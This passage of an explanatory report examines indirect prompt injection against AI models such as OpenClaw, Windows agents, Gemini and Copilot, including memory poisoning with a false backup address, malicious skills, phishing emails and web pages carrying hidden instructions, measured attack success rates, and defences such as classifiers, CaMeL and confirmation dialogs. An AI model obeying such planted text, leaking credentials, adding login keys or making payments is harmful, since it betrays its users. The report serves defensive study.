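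Owners can restrict who may give the assistant orders, for example with a list of approved senders. But that list only controls whose messages start the assistant, and other people's text can still enter its context. By default, OpenClaw keeps quoted replies, thread history and forwarded material even if they come from people who are not on the list. Emails and web pages also add text from other people. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) gives the example of an owner who asks for a summary of recent Slack conversations. If one of the messages contains an instruction, OpenClaw could carry it out with all the permissions of the gateway's account.

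The OpenClaw project usually closes reports of such attacks without action, unless the attacker also gets past a login, a policy or a sandbox. Its position is close to Anthropic's, though it is more candid about its software, which it describes as "both a product and an experiment". It publishes a stricter configuration that turns off commands and file access, but this removes much of what makes OpenClaw different from a chatbot.

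### Poisoned memory and a false backup address

OpenClaw keeps information between conversations in files, including one that describes its owner. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* criticises it for storing text from websites, the owner's commands and output from add-ons in the same way, with no record of how much to trust each and no expiry date. Weeks later, a sentence from a web page can therefore be retrieved with nothing to distinguish it from something the owner said.

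*Your Agent, Their Asset* tests the planting of false information in two phases. In the first, the researchers check whether the agent accepts the information, for example by comparing its files before and after. In the second, they measure how often the agent takes a harmful action once the information is there. In one scenario, the owner's file lists an attacker's address as the place where the owner keeps backups. The agent may later send passwords or keys to that address, even when the request it is responding to looks harmless.

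*Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) measures the second phase for long-term memory by putting the poisoned text in place beforehand, so the first phase always succeeds. The resulting rate overstates what an outsider could achieve. If an agent saved the false address in half of the attempts and acted on it in 60% of those, the complete attack would work 30% of the time.

### How often attacks on OpenClaw succeed

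*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* cites a security audit in which OpenClaw achieved 57% robustness against prompt injection. If that is the share of tests it passed, about 43% of the attacks succeeded. The score depends on which attacks the audit included, so it is not an estimate of the danger from a random email. But failing even one test in twenty would be serious for an assistant that runs commands without asking.

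*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) ran 205 tests on AutoClaw, one of the variants. The tests covered many kinds of hostile behaviour, so the results do not measure prompt injection specifically. Attacks succeeded in 102 tests (49.8%), mostly at the early stages of an intrusion. AutoClaw gathered information useful to an attacker in 13 of 14 reconnaissance tests, but only 2 of 20 attempts to gain a lasting foothold worked. With so few trials, the true rate for a foothold could be as high as 30%. In one successful attempt, AutoClaw added a key to the list of those allowed to log in to the computer, so an attacker with the matching key could return without using the assistant.

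Add-ons, which OpenClaw calls skills, are a separate danger. TechRadar's *Here are the OpenClaw security risks you should know about* explains that people share them through a public site, ClawHub, and the assistant can find and install them by itself. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) lists a fake finance skill that delivered malware in two stages. *Trojan's Whisper* (2026) studies subtler malicious skills, which add guidance that steers the agent's answers to routine programming questions. It counts an attack as successful if, depending on the skill, the agent leaks credentials, gives unsafe advice or inserts advertising. In all these cases, the attacker must get a skill installed, which is harder than sending a message.

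Reports about OpenClaw often combine these dangers with ordinary software faults and the assistant's own errors. They need different remedies:

| What goes wrong | What an outsider needs | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | Text that the assistant reads | Fewer tools, or approval before commands |
| A malicious skill | The owner or the assistant to install it | Checks on skills before installation |
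| A fault in the code, such as a way out of the sandbox | Access to the faulty function | A software update |
| A gateway open to the internet | Its address, and a missing or weak password | A correct configuration |
| The assistant's own mistake, such as deleting the wrong folder | Nothing | Backups, or approval before deletion |

The categories can overlap. The assistant can install skills itself, so an injected instruction might make it install a malicious one. One fault on OpenClaw's own list let text from one session contaminate another, so injected instructions could affect more than the session they entered.

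### A separate account for the agent in Windows

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) says that, unlike an ordinary desktop program, an agent gets its own Windows account and works in an "agent workspace", a separate session with its own desktop. Copilot Actions, which clicks and types in apps on the user's behalf, was the first to use the workspace. The agent can sort holiday photos in its session while the user writes a letter in another.

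The separate account lets Windows distinguish the agent's actions from the user's and give the agent fewer rights. An agent can request access to six folders in the user's personal directory: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first preview, turning the feature on made all six available. Later builds ask for consent, and the user can choose for each agent whether to always allow access, be asked every time, or never allow it. The choice covers all six folders together, so a user cannot allow access to Pictures but deny access to Documents.

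If a hostile document hijacked such an agent, the attacker would not automatically get files outside the six folders, including the settings and saved logins that many programs keep elsewhere in the user's directory. But Documents alone may contain tax returns and a passport scan, and the agent can change or delete files as well as read them. Files from strangers tend to arrive in Downloads, so a single grant covering both folders gives the agent private data and a source of hostile text. By default, the agent can also use any app installed for all users, normally including a web browser, which can complete the lethal trifecta by providing a way to send the data out.

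Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) warns that "cross-prompt injection", its name for indirect prompt injection, could come through documents or the screen and lead to data theft or malware installation. Microsoft keeps the agent feature off by default and advises people to understand the risks before turning it on.

Some of Microsoft's stated goals go further than the preview did. Microsoft wants users to approve every request for their data and every action, which seems to conflict with an "allow always" button. It also wants a log of the agent's activity that nobody can alter unnoticed. Microsoft says the separate session is more efficient for common tasks than a full virtual machine and still isolates the agent.

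Microsoft last updated its description of the feature on 5 December 2025. It still described the feature as an experiment for Windows Insiders, the volunteers who test early versions, and promised finer controls before general release. Microsoft may have changed the design or released it more widely since then.

| | Claude Desktop with a calendar and a command tool | OpenClaw with default settings | An agent in the Windows preview |
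|---|---|---|---|
| Account that runs the tools | The user's | Whichever account runs the gateway | The agent's own |
| Files a hijacked assistant could reach | All the user's files | All files open to that account | Six personal folders if allowed, and shared folders |
| Approval | For each tool, unless the user has waived it | None for commands | For folders and connectors, unless the user has waived it |
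| Evidence | A demonstration by LayerX | Tests by several research groups | Microsoft's design and warning |

Windows has the least documented access of the three products, but the differing evidence in the last row limits the comparison. Researchers have attacked the other two, while Microsoft's guide gives no attack success rate for its own product.

### Seven permissions and twelve routes

Many people who use these assistants know they are taking a risk. Composio's *OpenClaw is a Security Nightmare Dressed Up as a Daydream* quotes an owner whose OpenClaw assistant can log in to a bank account and could in theory empty it. The owner reasons that "all delegation involves risk" and that a human assistant might steal a credit card or fall for an impostor. Using OpenClaw replaces those risks with prompt injection, model errors and the owner's configuration mistakes.

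This is a sensible way to think about it, and an adult who has weighed the danger is entitled to accept it. The comparison with a human assistant is not entirely reassuring, though, because a person who found an entry in the boss's calendar asking them to download and run an unknown program would probably check first. An attacker would also have to fool each human assistant separately, whereas the same text might work on thousands of copies of the same model.

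Anthropic's defence also depends on users having known what they were agreeing to. The company advises users to treat MCP servers with the same caution as other third-party software. That helps against a malicious extension, but neither tool in LayerX's test was malicious. A careful user who investigated the calendar connection and the command tool would have found that each did what it was supposed to do. The danger came from having both, and users were not asked about the combination during installation.

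The gap grows with the number of tools. Suppose someone installs four tools that read outside text and three that can change something. They answer seven permission requests but open 4 × 3 = 12 routes by which a stranger's text could trigger an action. Geordie AI, which largely accepts Anthropic's position, concedes that users need to see more clearly which combinations are risky. For each connector tool that changes or deletes data, Anthropic lets users choose "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". None of these settings allows a command when the user requested it but requires approval when the same command comes from text in a calendar.

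Users bear some of the responsibility, because anyone who installs a command tool and waives its permission prompts has been told, at least in general terms, that the tool can do anything they can. But the vendor has the full list of connected tools and runs the software that passes text between them, so it is better placed to notice when text from a calendar entry is about to be run as a command. Leaving that check to the user is reasonable when a programmer is testing an experimental tool, but much less so when a product installs extensions with one click.

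Consent is even weaker for people who did not turn the assistant on themselves. Only an administrator can turn on the agent features on a shared Windows computer, but SecurityWeek reports that doing so turns them on for everyone who uses it. A parent could enable them for the whole family, although in later builds each agent must ask before opening the personal folders. Friends and colleagues who have written to an OpenClaw owner get no such prompt, though a hijacked assistant could leak their messages.

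## Hidden instructions found in real emails and web pages

Researchers carried out almost all the attacks described so far, using their own accounts and devices. Criminals have begun to try the same methods, but the public evidence is limited mainly to a few phishing emails and several scans of public websites.

### Phishing emails with a message for the assistant

On 7 October 2026 the email security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign aimed at both people and their AI assistants. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the sample email looked like ordinary internal correspondence. It had the same address as sender and recipient, and it came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge a sender's reputation.

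The email contained a password-protected attachment, which security software has trouble inspecting, and the password to open it. Opening the attachment would lead to malware or stolen login details. The email also contained hidden text meant to make any assistant summarising the inbox present the email as legitimate or urgent, so that someone who had ignored the email might go back and open it.

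For this attack to work, the assistant only has to describe an email misleadingly, much as Gemini did when Yair made it announce false messages. It doesn't have to call a tool or send any data. The attacker also loses little if the assistant ignores the text, because the attachment can still fool a person.

In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who acted on the task could wire money to the attacker.

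Mascellino notes that Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Neither Mascellino nor Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, reports that any assistant followed the hidden instructions. Arntz adds that hidden text may never reach the model, depending on how the email tool prepares a message.

Hidden text that reaches a model can change its summary of an email. ReversingLabs describes a laboratory test in which the security company Forcepoint sent an email to an unprotected summariser. The model received 1,009 characters, but the reader could see only 537 of them. The summaries repeated the hidden text's false information and left out the visible message. Commercial assistants usually have some protection, so this test doesn't show how they would have handled Barracuda's email.

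More than a year earlier, Barracuda had similarly claimed in *How attackers poison AI tools and defenses* (2025) that its analysts had found malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails. It gave no count, and its main example was a Copilot vulnerability that Microsoft had already fixed. The 2026 finding is better evidence because it describes an actual email.

### Invisible text with another purpose

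Emails can contain hidden text that isn't meant for an assistant. Microsoft (2026) checked customers' email for prompt injection by searching for a set of invisible characters that researchers had used to hide instructions from people. The first version of the search also matched the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain the same characters.

With those excluded, the search found about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. The daily count peaked at 2.37 million later that month, and volume stayed high until mid-May. About 96% of the flagged messages belonged to one phishing campaign offering business loans.

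Microsoft examined a sample and found that the senders had put an invisible character in the middle of words such as "funding" so that spam filters would not recognise them. It found no instructions to assistants. Before the campaign began, most of the remaining matches came from email security systems and researchers testing the technique. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) describes more than a million retail-themed phishing emails that also used hidden text to evade filters.

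A security company that counted every such message as an attack on AI would have reported millions of attacks. A few real injections could still be among the rest, but the sample shows that large-scale phishing operations in early 2026 were still putting their effort into getting past filters and deceiving people.

### Three searches of the web

Web pages are easier to study than email because anyone can collect them. In March and April 2026, Google and two security companies published the results of searches for text aimed at AI systems. Google used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, used that company's monitoring data, and Forcepoint used its own. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* presents Forcepoint's results.

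| | Unit 42 | Google | Sewani |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Monitoring data of unstated size | Monthly snapshots of 2–3 billion pages | Monitoring data of unstated size |
| Method | Detections sorted by the attacker's apparent aim | Search for stock phrases, then checks by Gemini and by people | Search for four stock phrases, then analysis of each site |
| Count | No total; 12 numbered cases and a scam advertisement | No total | 10 sites |
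| Nonsense, pranks or refusals | 28.6% for irrelevant output | "Many instances" of pranks | 3 |
| Promotion or search manipulation | 8.1% | Some, including automated attempts | 2 |
| Payments | 6.2% | Not a separate category | 2 |
| Theft of data | Not given separately | "A small number" | 1 |
| Destruction of data | 14.2% | "A number of websites" | 1 |

The remaining site on Forcepoint's list tried to send an assistant to an administrator's page. The grouping of the ten sites is based on Sewani's description of each one's aim. Unit 42's other categories include attempts to keep AI systems off a page and attempts to make them approve forbidden content. The latter category's share is 9.5% in Unit 42's text but 5.5% in its chart. The chart's shares add up to 99.5% with the higher figure and 95.5% with the lower one, so 9.5% is probably right.

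Unit 42 and Forcepoint both list the same website, which contains instructions for an AI agent to send $5,000 through PayPal. Adding their collections together would therefore count some sites twice.

Unit 42 and Forcepoint classify a page by the instructions it contains, which can make a joke look like a serious crime. An instruction to delete a database ranks as "critical" in Unit 42's scheme, even on a page that no assistant with access to a database is likely to read. One of Sewani's ten sites contains an instruction to refuse to answer and write a poem about corn instead, which Sewani calls a sophisticated denial-of-service attack. Another, which Sewani considers the most technically sophisticated, has a comment labelling it "AI funnies". Sewani interprets the label as a disguise, but the page could be a joke.

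Sewani concludes that criminals are using the technique, and that similar wording on several sites suggests organised tools. Website owners copying a joke from one another would produce the same similarity. Google examined a much larger collection and found mostly individuals who seemed to be running experiments or pranks. It did not find significant use of the advanced data theft methods researchers published in 2025.

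Some of the pages look criminal. Unit 42 found a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with 24 hidden attempts to persuade an automated reviewer to approve it. A real seller stood to gain from this, but the target was an advertising platform's checker, not a personal assistant. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a working ad checker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two more campaigns, which the security company Zscaler found. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other imitated a cryptocurrency service. The operators of both sites had pushed them up the search results, making an agent more likely to find them.

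### Businesses that want a recommendation

The clearest commercial use of these methods so far is marketing. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies had put hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. Clicking a button opened an assistant with a request already filled in, as in the CoSnitch attack on Copilot. Along with the request for a summary, the text included instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first.

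Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries that tried to plant instructions in the memory of ordinary people's assistants, a technique called memory poisoning. If it works, someone who once asked their assistant to summarise an article could later get biased advice about which product to buy. Microsoft did not count how many assistants saved the prompts. Google also found search manipulation text that seemed to come from an automated marketing tool, which suggests that some businesses find the method promising enough to use routinely.

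### What the counts leave out

All three web searches counted attempted injections. None checked whether an assistant that read the page followed the instructions, so the results can't be used to calculate an attack success rate or a number of victims.

These searches are also more likely to find crude attacks. Google and Forcepoint began by searching for well-known phrases, such as those that tell a model to disregard its instructions. An attack written as ordinary office prose, like the one OpenAI described against ChatGPT, would contain none of them. Searching for concealed text would not solve this, because 37.8% of the injections Unit 42 found were visible.

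The same phrases produce many false alarms. Most of Google's first matches were articles and research papers explaining prompt injection, so Google added two rounds of checking. The academic study *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) also searched part of Common Crawl, then added 3,346 snapshots from Censys and Shodan, which scan internet-connected computers and can find pages that no other site links to. Those 3,346 snapshots matched at least one sign of injection before the researchers validated them, so the number is not a count of attacks.

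A larger gap is that no web archive contains private messages. Common Crawl skips pages behind a login, including most social media, and doesn't collect emails, calendar invitations or WhatsApp messages, which are the channels the attacks on Gemini and Copilot used.

The best evidence of growth is Google's finding that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google does not give the starting number, so this could be a rise from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The Common Crawl snapshots it used also vary in size by up to half, and Google does not say whether it adjusted for that.

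Commercial interests affect how companies describe these findings. Barracuda, Forcepoint and Palo Alto Networks sell protection, so they benefit when customers are worried. Google and Microsoft benefit when customers trust the assistants they sell, although Microsoft also sells email protection. Microsoft published a result that made its own search for injections look less productive, which is reassuring given these incentives.

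### No confirmed victim

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a real attacker using hidden instructions to make a personal assistant act against its user. Google and Microsoft have reported no malicious use of the Gemini and Copilot flaws described earlier, and the phishing emails and web pages have no known victims.

Steve Wilson, who co-chairs an AI security project at OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has a similar view about email. He told ReversingLabs that attackers are experimenting with such attacks and that underground sellers offer tools for them, but that he had "not seen evidence" of routine, large-scale use. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) also reports that criminals are developing these tools.

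### Why the count might be low

One possible explanation is that the attacks are too difficult or pay too little. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) offers some support. Irarrázaval invited the public to email an OpenClaw assistant and try to make it reveal a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the secret never leaked. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a model trained to resist injection, and had a short list of rules against obeying emails.

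Those 6,000 attempts were not independent, so zero successes can't establish with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.05% (3 ÷ 6,000), as they would for independent attempts. Some people sent many versions of the same idea, and after about 500 emails the assistant noted in its memory that it was probably part of a security exercise. Irarrázaval also found that obvious attacks in a batch made the assistant more suspicious of the emails that followed, and changed the setup. A user's assistant would normally receive a single hostile email among ordinary ones.

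Even a leak rate of 0.05% might be enough for a criminal. The loan campaign sent more than a million emails in a single day, so that rate would have meant about 500 leaks if every recipient had used a similar assistant. Ordinary phishing was probably still more profitable, because few recipients would have had an assistant with access to anything valuable, while almost all could read a fake loan offer.

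Google thinks this is changing. In its view, attackers used to regard indirect injection as exotic, and hijacked AI systems often couldn't carry out the harmful action reliably. Assistants can now do more, and attackers can use AI to prepare attacks more cheaply.

The other explanation is that attacks go unnoticed. An employee whose data leaked through EchoLeak would have seen at most a broken image and had no reason to report it. The most capable assistants are also very new, so criminals have had little time to develop attacks on them, and investigators have had little time to find those attacks.

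The lack of known cases is fairly good evidence against widespread payment fraud. Someone who loses $5,000 will usually ask the bank what happened, and if many people lost money this way, some of those inquiries would probably lead back to an assistant. The lack of known cases is much weaker evidence against quiet theft of emails or appointments, because the victim wouldn't find anything missing.

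These searches provide the least evidence about attacks on one person, because none of them would be likely to find such an attack. The jealous spouse whom Nassi and colleagues imagined, for example, needs to succeed only once and has no reason to put the payload on a website or send it to many strangers.

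## Defences and how well they hold

Companies try to stop the model from following hostile text by training it, filtering what it reads and adding their own instructions. They also assume that some hostile text will get through, so they limit what the model can do. Training and filtering cause the user little inconvenience but offer no guarantee. Hard limits work regardless of what the model has read, but they also block some things the user wants.

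### Google's layers for Gemini

In June 2025 Google described five protections built around Gemini, in addition to the model's own training. According to The Hacker News (2025), they are meant to make attacks more difficult, expensive and complex, which is a more modest aim than preventing them. The cases in earlier sections suggest where each protection is weak.

| Layer | What it does | Known weakness |
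|---|---|---|
| Content classifiers | Separate models look for malicious instructions in emails, files and other content, so that Gemini can disregard them | New wording can get past them, as the email in EchoLeak got past Microsoft's |
| Added security instructions | Text placed around outside content reminds Gemini to do the user's task and ignore commands in the content | The reminder is only more text in the same context |
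| Link cleaning | Software removes suspicious web addresses and stops outside images from loading | A trusted site can redirect to another address |
| Confirmations | Gemini asks before a sensitive action, such as deleting an event | The user may not hear or understand the question |
| User notices | Gemini tells the user when Google has blocked something | They help only with attacks Google has detected |

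Nassi and colleagues listed the same five layers in their calendar study and noted that they were either ineffective or not yet in place when the attacks worked. The notification attack was a fairer test because Google had strengthened its defences by then. It still got past the confirmations until Google improved its classifier. In a later post, Google wrote that indirect injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

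The protection a classifier adds can range from almost none to substantial. In Anthropic's tests of its browser extension, an attacker with 100 attempts per environment succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 without added safeguards. The extension's original safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced it to 1.4%.

### Training against an automated attacker

Adversarial training changes the model itself. Developers build an automated attacker, collect the texts that fool the model, and train the model to carry on with the user's task when such texts appear. They can then run the attacker against the improved model and repeat the process. Google DeepMind (2025) said that searching for weaknesses by hand was too slow, so it built a system that attacks Gemini continuously.

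OpenAI trained an attacker model called GPT-Red through self-play, rewarding it for finding successful attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. On OpenAI's indirect injection tests, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate for the newer GPT-6 Astra was 0.21%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026).

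That is an eighteenfold improvement, but OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train Astra and to test it. A model trained against one attacker may not resist others equally well, so a test from outside the company is a better guide to Astra's resistance.

### The Gray Swan results

The main outside test comes from Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems. It ran public competitions in which people tried to hijack leading models, then turned about 1,800 of the attacks into a benchmark covering coding, tool use and control of a computer through its screen. An attack succeeds if the model takes a harmful action, such as leaking private data, deleting files or making a payment. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse the competitions. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, so some of the companies the benchmark ranks also helped with the research behind it.

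| Model | Chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

These figures come from two system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, also from September 2026, reports scores between 24% and 53% for most of the rival models it compared. Single-attempt attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time.

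Small differences between the companies' results mean little. The two cards report results on slightly different sets of attacks, and OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on, while Anthropic tested without its protections against injection. Gray Swan also selected attacks that worked on many models, rather than tailoring them to the model under test. Anthropic reports only on models that the competitions did not target, because targeted models usually do worse.

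A model's score can also change when the attacks change. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave Opus 5's rate as 2.0% after 15 attempts. The model's rate was 4.8% in the September card, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report.

Even so, companies now publish far more than they did. In June 2026 VentureBeat found that Google had released no injection figures for Gemini 3 models and OpenAI had released a single score based on known attacks. OpenAI has since dropped that test because recent models pass it too easily. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that cheaper models are improving as well. This matters for assistants because developers often use such models for quick, repetitive jobs.

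### One per cent, a hundred times

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. Each try fails with probability 0.99, so all 100 fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%.

Real attempts are not independent, and repeating them raises the success rate less than it would if they were. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Independent attempts with a 4.7% success rate would have succeeded about 38% of the time with ten and more than 99% with a hundred.

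One likely reason is that a model is much more vulnerable in some situations than in others. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time in half of its tasks and never in the rest. The average is still 1%, but after 100 tries on the same task, the chance of at least one success is about 87% if the task is in the vulnerable half and zero if it isn't, or 43% overall.

Emailing one person a hundred times may alert them, but an attacker can instead open an account with the same assistant, try a hundred versions there, and send the victim only the best one. Yair found his way past Google's confirmations by this sort of trial and error. The success rate for a single attempt therefore understates the risk from a patient attacker.

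### When the attacker adapts

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues tested this idea in *The Attacker Moves Second* on twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Their developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but had mostly tested them against fixed lists of attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead used automated search, reinforcement learning and human competitors, with each attempt adjusted in response to earlier failures. These attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

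Both models and attackers have improved since then. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. By September, Gray Swan had trained a stronger automated attacker, which succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts against the newer Opus 5. The two tests differed in more than the model, but the February result clearly did not establish that coding agents were secure against prompt injection.

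The card for Fable 5.1 shows how much the result depends on the setting and the attacker. The attacker had practised on the scenarios used in every test except the browser test.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Success without injection safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
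| Control of a computer screen | 200 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 2.64%, 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

Safeguards cut the stronger attacker's success rate in coding by more than three quarters, which is a large benefit if the attacker gets only one try. They protected only two more scenarios when the attacker got 200 tries.

Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real conditions, because real attackers don't know the exact task and risk being detected each time they try. It also found that every successful attack in the stronger test was on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in place of Fable 5.1 when a cybersecurity safety filter detects a sensitive request. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

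This result is encouraging for Fable 5.1, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the filter determined which requests each model received and may have sent the more dangerous ones to Opus 4.8. The result also does little to reassure users, who get whichever model the product assigns them. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

The zero for browsers also needs careful interpretation, because testers wrote those attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and reused them on later models. The attacker could not adapt to Fable 5.1 or its safeguards. Opus 5 had earlier scored zero in 129 browser scenarios, which led The Decoder to suggest that Anthropic might have solved the problem. Fable 5.1's result is good evidence that reused attacks will fail, but much weaker evidence about new ones.

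### Why layers don't simply multiply

Anthropic uses two safeguards against prompt injection in its products. One inspects tool results before the model acts on them, and the other checks the model's tool calls and blocks dangerous ones. If two safeguards each missed one attack in ten, and their errors were independent, only one attack in a hundred would get through both.

The coding results suggest that different defences often miss the same attacks. With the stronger attacker, inspecting tool results reduced the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, about a fifth of the original rate. The same proportional reduction would have taken the rate against Claude Sonnet 5 from 19.47% to about 4%, but it fell only to 15.76%. Apparently, the inspection tended to miss the same few attacks that could fool Sonnet 5. A second check adds most when it looks for something different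 from the first, such as where an email is going instead of how its text sounds.

### CaMeL, or planning before reading

Google's published approach to securing agents combines defences that depend on a model's reasoning with deterministic controls of the kind Apple recommends. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, mostly from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, proposed CaMeL, the most thorough design based on deterministic controls, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 suggestion to use two models, one that can act and one that reads untrusted text.

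Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Priya the floor plan she wanted, and says the file name and her address are in Monday's meeting notes. Someone with access to the notes has replaced Priya's address with their own and added a command to forward the user's inbox.

| Step | What happens | What the hostile notes can do |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | A planning model sees the request and the list of tools. It writes a short program that opens the notes, extracts an address and a file name, fetches the file and sends it | Nothing, because this model never reads the notes |
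| Fetch | Ordinary software runs the program and opens the notes, labelling them with their source and permitted readers | Nothing yet |
| Extract | A second model, which has no tools, picks out the address and the file name | Supply the wrong address |
| Label | The software records that the address came from the notes, and that only the user and Priya may read the floor plan | Nothing, because the model cannot change the labels |
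| Check | Before sending, the software compares the recipient with the file's permitted readers | Nothing, because the attacker isn't one of them. The software blocks the email or asks the user |

The fixed plan blocks the command to forward the inbox, because the program has no line that does so and the model that read the command has no tools. The labels protect the address, which the plan can't do because the user did ask for an address from the notes. A model reads the role markers described earlier and may disregard them, but software enforces these labels and the model can't override them.

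This protection blocks only actions that violate the policy. If the notes named a different file that Priya was also allowed to read, the check would pass and she would get the wrong file. The protection also depends on someone writing a policy for each tool and keeping the lists of permitted readers accurate.

### The cost in lost tasks

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks for agents that handle email, banking, travel and workplace chat. It completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. An earlier version of the paper reported 67% for CaMeL. CaMeL also needed nearly three times as much text from its models, which makes it slower and more expensive.

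Some useful requests do not fit CaMeL's design. If a user says "do whatever the plumber asked for by email", nobody can write the plan before reading the email. CaMeL could stop and ask the user what to do next, but the user would then have to do much of the assistant's work.

Later research has tried to reduce these costs or extend the idea. Fides, a system that Microsoft researchers described in 2025, keeps the usual loop of tool calls but hides untrusted text from the planning model unless the task requires it. Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, applied the approach to agents that work through a screen. Their planner writes all the possible branches in advance, such as what to do if a login page appears, instead of choosing each tap after seeing the screen.

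The design kept at most 57% of the performance of the strongest models on a test of computer tasks, whereas CaMeL kept about 92% (77 ÷ 84) on AgentDojo. Attackers could still alter what was on the screen to make the agent follow the wrong branch of a legitimate plan. For phone agents that must work with any app, this is a large loss of performance for incomplete protection.

### Removing one ability

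Meta's Rule of Two is simpler to apply. It allows an assistant to have only two of three properties without human supervision: reading untrusted content, accessing private data and communicating with outsiders. An email assistant has all three, so its designer has to remove one or have someone supervise it.

The designer of an email assistant could let it read only messages from trusted senders, which would be awkward for anyone who deals with customers. Another option is to let it read incoming messages from anyone but not the rest of the mailbox, so it could sort new enquiries but not look up earlier ones. A third is to let it read everything and write drafts that only the user can send. Drafting keeps most of the convenience, but a designer can easily misjudge whether an assistant can send data out, as with EchoLeak, where displaying an answer was enough to leak data.

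The rule applies to a single session, so an assistant could read a stranger's email in one session and start a new one before accessing private files. This removes the stranger's text from the context, unless the assistant has saved some of it in memory. Memory therefore has to count as untrusted content if strangers can influence what goes into it.

Operating system permissions, such as Android's limits on apps or the separate account for agents in Windows, also cap the damage, but an attack that stays within those permissions still works.

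### What undo can repair

Some harm is reversible. Nassi and colleagues' risk scores rate a deleted meeting or a switched-off light as a minor disruption because the user can easily put it right. An assistant that logs its changes and offers to reverse them could therefore do many small jobs without asking first.

Undo helps only if the user notices the change. A user who doesn't check the log won't know to restore a dentist's appointment deleted from next month's calendar. Undo also can't recall data from an attacker's server. A short delay before sending messages gives the user a chance to cancel, but only if the phone shows what it is about to send and the user is looking.

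### Who asks the question

A confirmation is safest when the model cannot influence it. In the notification attack, the attacker dictated the question Gemini asked. Ordinary software on the phone could instead create the question from the tool call, show the real recipient or the name of the door lock, and accept only a tap or a fingerprint. If the agent can press buttons on the screen, the phone must block it from pressing the confirmation button.

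Such a dialog would have exposed the hidden request to open the window, but it would not always give the user enough information. "Send Floorplan.pdf to this address?" is accurate, but the user has to know that the address isn't Priya's to spot the problem. A label such as "this address came from the meeting notes, not your contacts" would give them a reason to check.

Many confirmations still depend on the model deciding to ask. OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on when to pause, for example before a purchase, and measured its effect in simulated workplaces with confusing instructions and permissions. The simulations tested some of the harmful actions that injection attacks can cause, but did not include the attacks themselves. With the policy, unauthorised transactions by GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, and data leaks from 14.1% to 8.8%. Astra made fewer mistakes without the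 policy than Sol did. With it, Astra's unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, while its leaks stayed about the same, going from 4.3% to 4.5%.

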